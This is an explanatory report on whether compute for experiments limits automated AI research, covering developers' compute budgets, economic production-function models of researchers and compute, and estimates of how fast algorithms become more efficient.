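# Compute for experiments as a bottleneck on automated AI research

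## What experiment compute is and why it may limit automated research

AI companies improve their models largely by trial and error. Researchers think of a change to how a model works or learns, write the code for it, and train a model with the change to see whether it helps. The training occupies specialized chips, often many of them, for days or weeks. *Experiment compute* is the computing power a company uses for these tests, rather than for training its final released models or serving its users. The rest of the work (having the idea, writing the code, interpreting the result) is *cognitive labor*, whether people or AI systems do it.

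AI systems already do a good part of that labor. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, according to its *When AI builds itself*. If thinking becomes cheap and plentiful, the supply of experiments may limit progress instead. If that limit is loose, AI systems that improve AI software could bring about accelerating progress without any added hardware, which researchers call a *software intelligence explosion*. If it is tight, progress can't get far ahead of data center construction.

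A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Training* adjusts them on example text until the model predicts text well, and *inference* is running the model afterwards, for instance to answer a user. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Companies usually pay for capacity by the *GPU-hour*, which is one AI chip running for one hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that ordinary training runs an Nvidia H800 chip at 15% to 35% of its peak speed. That is very roughly a billion billion operations per GPU-hour, and they assume a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.

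### The life of one research idea

Suppose a researcher wants to change the attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. In the standard design, the model compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The researcher suspects that most of these comparisons are useless and that the model could select a few hundred worth making.

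Getting to this hypothesis takes reading, some mathematics and a memory of what others have tried. It takes no chips to speak of, unless the researcher is an AI system, which needs chips to think at all. (For one week in July 2026, Anthropic put AI-driven research at about 12% of its AI R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).)

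Next someone has to write the code. The new layer must be both correct and fast, and a subtle bug can make a good idea appear to fail. This step is nearly all cognitive labor and needs only a handful of chips for testing.

For the first real test, the researcher trains two small models on the same text, one with the old layer and one with the new, and compares how well they predict text that neither was trained on. One pair is rarely enough, because a small difference may be luck and the new layer may need different training settings.

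Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Assuming 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have used about 173 million GPU-hours and cost about $350 million. A test one ten-thousandth that size would use about 17,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000, and 256 chips could finish it in just under three days.

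If the new layer does better, researchers test it in larger runs, because a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a big one. Anthropic ran into this in April 2026, after giving a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and finding that out required testing it on those models.

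The next test of the attention layer might be a *near-frontier experiment*, one that uses a fixed and sizeable share of the compute in a company's largest training run. At 1% of the GPT-4.5 figures above, a single run takes 1.7 million GPU-hours, costs about $3.5 million, and keeps 10,000 chips busy for a week. The cost doubles if the laboratory has no model of that size with the old layer to compare against. The chips cost a hundred times more than in the previous test and the engineers have more crashes to deal with, but the scientific thinking has hardly increased, since someone still looks at two curves and decides whether to go on.

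The last step is to adopt changes in a *frontier training run*, which trains the developer's largest and most capable model. Staff choose which candidate changes to combine, test the combination in preparatory runs (known in the industry as "derisking runs"), and then commit tens of thousands of chips for months. A change that isn't included at the start usually has to wait for the next run.

Most kinds of work in AI research consist of thinking. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a small study of AI researchers and engineers that divided their work into six parts: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. If people do the rest, only running the experiments needs chips on a large scale.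 Anthropic describes a similar split among its own staff in 2026. Writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time, though they still use compute, and people are left to decide which experiments are worth running.

### Where a developer's compute goes

A developer has to divide its chips between experiments, final training runs and serving users. The best published breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports put OpenAI's training compute at $3 billion, its inference compute at $1.8 billion, and its research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute for 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between training and research, Epoch AI added the two to get about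 $5 billion of *R&D compute*, the computing power for all research and development.

It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, using the number of chips, days of training and prices for GPT-4.5, and operation counts for the other models, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. These runs came to about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending. The margin of error is wide, but even the top of every range for GPT-4.5 gives about $1.2 billion, which is under a quarter of the R&D total. The totals are also uncertain. They come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year are projections, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

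Because one company's figures for one year could be a fluke, Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI has worked out 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports the company's split for the first half of 2026, taken from that filing.

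| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final runs as share of R&D compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% | Denain and Wu; Epoch AI |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | no figure | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | no figure | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2025 (projection) | about $9 billion | no figure | no figure | Epoch AI |
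| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | no figure | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third of $8.9 billion | no figure | Downing |

Final training runs account for less than half of R&D spending at all three companies with a figure for them. Besides experiments in the strict sense, the rest covers synthetic data (text that models generate for other models to learn from), basic research, and models that the company trained but never released. The 90% for OpenAI is therefore an upper limit on the share spent on experiments.

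A dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, so the percentages of spending don't translate directly into percentages of operations. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and people stop to debug, whereas a final run keeps the hardware steadily busy. A better-organized laboratory could recover some of this waste.

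The 2025 and 2026 figures separate R&D from serving users but don't break R&D down further, so the evidence on how a frontier developer splits its R&D compute still comes from OpenAI in 2024. GPT-5 offers one hint that experiments have kept their share since then. Its final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks its development probably took more compute overall, including experiments, because OpenAI's R&D spending had grown so much in between.

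Spending on compute is growing very fast. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI. People disagree about how a laboratory would fare with abundant AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips, and no leading laboratory has yet been in that situation.

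### The dispute

If a laboratory gained a million capable AI researchers overnight but no extra chips, would its progress speed up enormously or only somewhat?

Skeptics of a large speed-up start from the fact that machine learning is empirical. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the simplest form of their argument, though it mostly disagrees with them. Nobody can work out from first principles whether a new attention layer will help a large model, so someone has to test it, which takes compute. A million automated researchers could quickly produce a million proposals, but would then have to wait for the same chips as before. They could use those chips more carefully, but only up to a point. Progress would then slow, because the easy discoveries come first and each further one takes more experiments.

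The reasoning resembles Amdahl's law in computer science, which Toner and colleagues explain in their account of automated research. Speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. If the attention-layer project takes ten weeks and the researchers spend five of them waiting for runs, the project would still take five weeks with infinitely fast thinking. Toner and colleagues apply the law to tasks that AI can't do and list access to compute separately as another possible bottleneck, but the same arithmetic applies to time spent waiting for runs.

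On the other view, the million researchers would change what goes into the queue. Forethought lists what they could do: test on smaller models, design more informative experiments, stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear, speed up every piece of the software, and come up with much better ideas. A hurried human team might launch ten versions of the attention layer and let all ten run to the end. A team with unlimited time to think might show on paper that six of them are equivalent, find the bug in a seventh before launch, and stop two of the others on the first day. Some improvements, such as better *scaffolding* (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps), barely need large experiments. Forethought argues that the skeptic is right only if compute blocks all of these routes.

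Some evidence suggests that careful thought can get more training out of the same chip. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Savings close to 52-fold are unlikely in a laboratory's main training code, because expert engineers have already spent years tuning it. The test also has a fixed goal and quick results, which the experiment with the attention layer at 1% of frontier scale lacks.

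Both camps accept that research needs both researchers and compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work, and that "compute without researchers has nothing worth running." Forethought grants that compute may well become a hard limit eventually. It still gives a 10% to 40% chance that *effective compute* (physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) rises a hundred-thousandfold in under a year on fixed hardware. So the camps disagree mostly about how far AI could progress before compute limits it. Economists express this as how easily one input can replace the other.

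Simply watching laboratories automate more of their work may not settle it. The participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau can each explain away contrary observations, and that a bottleneck nobody has seen yet may be absent or may just not have started to bind. Narrower facts would tell the two views apart better:

- How well small runs predict large ones. If a test at one ten-thousandth of frontier scale reliably picks the right attention layer, a laboratory can try a hundred ideas for the price of one near-frontier experiment.
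- How much of today's experiment compute goes on idle chips, buggy runs and tests whose outcome a better researcher would have foreseen.
- Whether better algorithms make the decisive experiments cheaper, or whether those experiments have to grow along with the frontier training run.
- How much of the time between idea and adoption consists of runs that must follow one another, since more thinkers can't shorten a run that is already under way.
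- What happened to progress where researchers and compute grew at different rates. Clean cases are hard to find, because companies have tended to add both at once: Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year over the same period in which Claude took over most of its coding.

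## Economic models with researchers and compute as inputs

The standard formula for output from two inputs is the *CES production function*, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labor and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 5 means progress five times as fast as now. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the margin. With α = 0.5, 1% more compute speeds up progress by about half a percent, and so does 1% more labor. Davidson picks 0.5 because he infers that both inputs are worth a lot at present, since companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

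The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), they are complements, as trucks and drivers are. At ρ = 0 (σ = 1), the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), known as *Cobb-Douglas*. More labor then always helps, but with compute fixed and α = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the labor to double its pace.

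### The ceiling

Suppose compute stays at K = 1 while labor grows without limit. K^ρ is then 1 for any ρ. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and so does the whole labor term. Y therefore approaches α^(1/ρ) and can't rise above it. With α = 0.5, this ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32 when ρ = −0.2, and about 6 when ρ = −0.4.

For a hundredfold rise in labor at ρ = −0.2, L^ρ is about 0.40. The average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70, and 0.70^(−5) is about 6, so a hundred times the labor brings six times the pace. The same steps give the rest of this table, all at α = 0.5:

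| Labor, with compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| no limit | no limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

The columns are almost identical at four times the labor, so a laboratory in the early stages of automation could hardly tell which one applied to it. They differ widely at a thousand times the labor, which is roughly where full automation might begin. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

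The ceiling is very sensitive to α, although Forethought treats it as the less important parameter. One way to estimate α is from budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cost-minimizing company spends on each input in proportion to how strongly output responds to it. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from 6 to under 3 at ρ = −0.4.

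### From faster labor to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks that AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas. His formula, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), is:

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff and experiments all ran X times faster should progress X times faster. Labor here means *serial labor acceleration*, which is how many times faster every employee would have to work without AI to match the progress they make with it. A factor of 4 is equivalent to everyone working four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. This is more useful than having four times as many staff, because a larger staff would duplicate some of each other's work.

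If labor becomes four times faster and compute stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt thinks about two-thirds of overall AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third). This assumes that training runs keep growing at their present rate. If hardware stopped growing, the one-third from larger training runs would disappear.

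Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. Quadrupling labor speeds up overall progress by about a third if the exponent is 0.3 and doubles its speed if the exponent is 0.7. Doubling the speed of overall progress requires a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3 on his central figures, about 21 at the low exponent, and under 4 at the high one. For increases of this size, the exponent matters much more than the choice between Cobb-Douglas and a mildly negative ρ. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes below about thirtyfold, and an explosion would involve millions of AI researchers, a much larger change.

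### Why an explosion needs more than a high ceiling

This gives the pace of progress at one moment, for a given amount of labor. An explosion also requires progress to sustain itself. Each improvement gives a laboratory more or better AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) sets this out with a growth model from the economist Charles Jones:

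growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, given that parallel researchers duplicate some work. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves only if the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, are greater than 1.

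If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then r = 1.25 and each doubling of efficiency takes 87% as long as the one before. These times have a finite sum, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite after about eight times the length of the first doubling. In practice, physical limits would prevent this. If λ stays at 1 but β = 1.25, then r = 0.8 and progress slows, with each doubling taking 19% longer than the last.

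This model contains no experiments. Epoch AI warned that it overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter and software progress doesn't make them much cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function in place of E and worked out what an explosion would then take:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is still r above 1, because labor can eventually do without extra compute.
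- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labor's exponent has to exceed 1. At α = 0.5, r must be above 2, and with Greenblatt's exponents above 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute takes two-thirds of spending raises the bar to 3, which is higher than any of their central estimates of r.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a constant number of human researchers could set one off without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

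The last of these conditions describes the long run. Progress could still accelerate for a while first, as long as r times labor's current share of the contribution to progress stays above 1. At α = 0.5, that share starts at one-half. After a hundredfold rise in labor, it is 28% at ρ = −0.2 and 14% at ρ = −0.4, so further acceleration would need r above 3.5 or 7, respectively. Progress can still be fast after it stops accelerating. In the thousandfold row of the table, research runs at ten times today's pace at ρ = −0.2, although it would slow from there as ideas got harder to find.

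Cunningham and colleagues don't choose a formula for how people, AI systems and experiments combine, because they argue that nobody understands this well enough to write one down. They argue that only the local response matters, meaning how much research effort rises when models get slightly better. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, and calculate that acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared in early 2025. This estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They expect the response to have grown recently. A shortage of experiment compute would reduce it again, but that shortage might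 not limit research until labor is far more abundant, so crossing 15% would show only that acceleration had begun.

### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's replies

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues that complementarity would stop a software intelligence explosion early. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but doesn't show how much. Lacking an estimate from AI research, Epoch AI uses one from US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated σ between labor and capital at 0.7. At that value, it says, an explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. It adds that programming libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of research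 without a dramatic speed-up.

Davidson wasn't sure where Epoch AI's tenfold figure came from. He reconstructed the argument from the ceiling on speed, which is about 6 when σ = 0.7 (ρ of about −0.4). The figure can also be reached from labor's share. At σ = 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor cuts that share from one-half to 27%, and acceleration beyond that point requires r above 3.7, about twice the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

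A ceiling of 6 would probably also rule out the hundred-thousandfold gain within a year that Davidson counts as an explosion. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, a gain that large would require an average pace more than ten times today's. If they improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, it would require five times today's pace, which a ceiling of 6 barely allows. So if the manufacturing figure applies to AI research, Epoch AI is right or very nearly right. However, Epoch AI calls its evidence low in quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more.

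Davidson first objects that the figure can't be extrapolated that far. Studies of this kind typically observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists use it largely for its mathematical convenience. This is a good reason to put little weight on 0.7, but not to think that the true constraint is looser, and it applies just as much to Davidson's own best guess that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that economists have validated the growth models behind r only where growth was a few percent a year.

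He also objects that the economic estimates cover more workers but not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best one rather than its median one. If that is roughly right, improvements within the human range would account for most of the speedup that a ceiling of 6 allows, and ρ = −0.4 starts to look too pessimistic. But if a brilliant researcher is just equivalent to many ordinary ones, brilliance only adds to L, and the ceiling holds for any L. His objection works only if better researchers learn more from each experiment, which amounts to having more K.

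In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection to adding up all labor into one number. Doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks, and the tasks that only humans can do limit research. More capable AI raises that limit by taking over some of these tasks, while more efficient AI supplies the labor to approach it. An explosion requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough. It can happen even with σ below 1, provided the scarce input keeps becoming less necessary. However, the scarce input in this model is human labor. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out experiment compute, and AI systems could take over every human task without any experiment needing fewer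 chips.

Another of Davidson's replies draws on Jones's observation that labor and capital replace each other more easily over long periods than over short ones. A factory can't do much with a sudden influx of workers, but over the years firms invent methods that suit the new mix, and in the long run the economy looks close to Cobb-Douglas. Davidson suggests that AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks. He is probably right that reorganizing would make substitution easier, but the timescale is doubtful because new research methods need testing too. A laboratory that wants to rely on small experiments has to run large ones to check that the small ones predict their results, as was necessary for the Claude agents' result on weak supervision. Even complete success would raise ρ only to 0, which would remove the ceiling but not the requirement that r exceed 2 or 3.

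The reply that Davidson ranks highest is that there are many routes to better AI and only one has to work. In a CES function with negative ρ, the scarcest input limits output. But a laboratory short of compute would naturally choose the route that best suits abundant labor, such as better scaffolding. This is the strongest of the replies because it challenges the form of the equation and not just the value of a parameter. However, the routes may be parts of one system rather than alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, whose compute requirements add up. If both use the same amount at first and AI reduces one to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Some routes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast. The argument therefore makes a burst of progress likely,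 but a hundred-thousandfold gain would require at least one route that needs little compute and has a great deal of room for improvement.

Davidson also doubts the low ceilings. After talking with AI researchers about what unlimited labor could do, he considers a maximum pace below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. His judgment is informed, but skeptics dispute it, so it can't count for much against them. He concludes that compute probably won't limit progress early on, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labor has grown about a hundred-thousandfold. The table weakens this claim, since when labor has grown a thousandfold, the pace is already 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other.

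### One slow researcher and an abacus

Greenblatt raised a more basic objection to the way both sides used the formula. One example is a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. People there could apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times faster than Bob. Real companies are far more than four times faster than Bob. In a second example, today's researchers have only a man with an abacus to do their computing. Because the formula treats researchers and compute symmetrically, they could conclude that modern chips would speed them up only about fourfold, which is absurd.

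Davidson answered that α = 0.5 describes a world in which both inputs are valuable at the margin, as they are now. In Bob's world labor would be desperately scarce and extra chips nearly worthless, so α = 0.5 would be unjustified there. The arithmetic supports this. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, Bob supplies a ten-thousandth of its labor. With today's constants and ρ = −0.4, his pace is about 0.0005 of the laboratory's, and unlimited labor would speed him up about ten-thousandfold. The absurd result comes from setting α = 0.5 again in a world where that value is wrong. The two cases therefore don't refute the CES function, but they show that a ceiling of 6 holds only if labor and compute are in balance today.

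Greenblatt's historical argument against that claim is stronger. By his estimate, the compute available for AI experiments changed by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, while research labor changed by three or four. If the two inputs are in balance now and ρ is −0.4, then in 2012 compute would have accounted for about 98% of the contribution to progress, and extra researchers would have been almost useless. That value of ρ also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, and Greenblatt thinks they plainly did not. At ρ = −0.2, labor's share in 2012 is about 14%, which is easier to accept. Davidson found the argument fairly compelling and took it as further reason to keep ρ above −0.2.

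He also described a way to defend the skeptic's position. K could stand for the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory has the compute to run, rather than for its total compute. The compute used in training runs has grown about as fast as total compute or faster, so this number has barely risen in a decade and may have fallen. He guessed that effective labor has grown only about tenfold. On this reading, the two inputs have grown by similar enough amounts that even ρ = −0.4 fits the historical record, and companies have to keep buying compute to keep the number of near-frontier experiments from falling.

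Greenblatt's third thought experiment also applies to this version. He imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would be ten times slower than OpenAI, he argues, then a company whose staff think ten times faster and all match OpenAI's best should be at least ten times faster. It would be odd if the benefits of better labor ran out at exactly the level of today's researchers.

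Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, but the inference is weaker than it looks. On a CES curve with ρ = −0.4, cutting labor to a hundredth of today's level slows progress by a factor of about 25, while raising it a hundredfold speeds progress up by a factor of only 4. It is also not odd for the curve to bend near the present level, because companies choose how much to spend on researchers and on chips, and a company with far too much of one would buy more of the other. Greenblatt's objections do rule out a low ceiling based on raw compute. A low ceiling remains possible if useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier training run, because then cheaper chips and better algorithms may not let a laboratory run more of them.

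## Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Davidson argues in Forethought's note that a laboratory with no new chips can still run more experiments each year if each experiment needs less computing. Researchers need experiments rather than chips, so algorithms that are twice as efficient let them run twice as many experiments on the same hardware. Software progress would then increase both inputs to research, and the ceilings in the CES model would disappear because they come from holding one input fixed.

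Davidson expects skeptics to reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't let a lab run more of them. Both positions can be right about different kinds of experiments.

### Fixed capability or a fixed share of the frontier

Let K be the compute a laboratory has for experiments in a year, A its algorithmic efficiency (set to 1 today), and F the compute used in its frontier training run.

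Some experiments need a model with a minimum level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of training models to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. If a good enough model takes c operations to train today, it will take c/A once algorithms are A times as efficient. With K operations available, the laboratory can then run K × A / c experiments, so the number rises in proportion to A.

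Other experiments have to resemble the frontier run. The researcher with the new attention layer wants to know whether its advantage will hold in the company's next flagship model, and may not trust a test with less than 1% of that model's compute. If s is the share required, each test takes s × F operations and the laboratory can run K / (s × F) of them. A doesn't appear in this formula because better algorithms improve the test model and the flagship equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

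OpenAI's figures for 2024 give a sense of the numbers. The company spent at most about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final training runs, enough for about 1,300 tests at 1% of the GPT-4.5 run. Suppose algorithms then became ten times as efficient and OpenAI got no more chips:

| | Before | After, if experiments need a fixed capability | After, if experiments need a fixed share of F |
|---|---|---|---|
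| Cost of one experiment | $3.5 million | $350,000 | $3.5 million |
| Experiments per year | 1,300 | 13,000 | 1,300 |
| AI labor | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Research effort, Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Research effort, ρ = −0.4 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 |

The last three rows assume that AI systems do all the research and become ten times cheaper to run. Research effort comes from the CES formula with α = 0.5, with the number of experiments in place of compute.

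Some experiments take a fixed number of steps with an existing model, such as a short round of extra training, rather than training one from scratch. Greenblatt considers these in an appendix on algorithmic improvement and AI labor. If the model stays a fixed distance behind or ahead of the laboratory's AI researchers, the compute needed for the experiment falls exactly as fast as the compute needed to run the researchers. He expects the compute needed to train a model from scratch to fall by less, so experiments that do this would have to keep shrinking relative to the frontier.

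### If labor and experiments both grow with efficiency

Whitfill and Wu concluded that if labor and compute are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find. A commenter on their post objected that doubling software efficiency doubles both the cognitive labor and the number of experiments.

A CES function doubles when both inputs double, whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the growth model, research effort would therefore rise in proportion to A, and an explosion would again require only that r exceed 1, as in the version without experiments.

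Whitfill and Wu agreed that this was a good point, but it assumes a single kind of efficiency applies to both inputs. Experiments are mostly training, while AI labor is inference, and the efficiency of each may improve at a different speed. If the inputs are complements, the slower one holds back the other. The discussion led to a stricter condition when the two efficiencies are separate, which is that r has to exceed 1 for both unless ideas get easier to find.

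The objection also fails for experiments that need a fixed share of the frontier run, because A then cancels out. A laboratory could avoid this for a while by holding the capability of its best model constant and training it with less and less compute, so that F falls as A rises and K/F increases. But when it trains a more capable model, it will have to rely on discoveries that it has never tested at that scale.

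### How fast efficiency is improving

Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the rate from models that companies happened to release, often without knowing how much compute was used to train them. Public data on the later stages of training, such as training to reason, is especially scarce.

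The estimates also measure different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models and separated the gains that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. The shared gain was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) looked only at models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any before them. Such models benefit from everything their developers could learn from earlier and larger models, which helps explain Scher's much higher rate.

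Inference efficiency is the relevant figure for the cost of AI labor. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the falling prices of openly available models, which many companies can compete to offer, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Tadepalli pooled their estimate with three from training. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers an older set of 231 models.

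| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best guess | Training to a given capability | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training to a given test score, shared gains only | about 3.5× |
| Scher | Training to a capability that others have already reached | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model at a given score on science questions | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
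| Tadepalli, pooled | Mostly running models, partly training them | 2.5× |
| Epoch AI, older models | The first and largest stage of training | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed at algorithmic progress of about fourfold a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At threefold to tenfold a year, a laboratory with fixed hardware would soon be able to run many more experiments at a given level of capability. The rates for training and inference also overlap, which gives some support to the idea that the compute needed for experiments and the compute needed for AI labor fall together.

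However, these averages may overstate the gains for small experiments. One of the four estimates in Tadepalli's pool counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and it is just 9% a year. If most of the gains appear only in large training runs, the compute needed for a small experiment has fallen by much less than the headline rates suggest.

Mertens and colleagues also found that, among major developers, the compute needed to reach one low test score fell 50-fold in about two years. Over roughly the same period, the compute used for the best model in their data rose about 5,000-fold. The second figure exaggerates the trend because it starts from Llama 2 70B, which was not the largest model of its day. Still, the compute needed for an experiment with a fixed goal clearly fell a lot, while 1% of frontier compute became a much larger amount.

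### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set level of accuracy at predicting text. Contestants all use eight H100 chips and compete to finish fastest. Since the target and the hardware stay the same, the record times show how the compute needed for an experiment at that level of capability changes over time.

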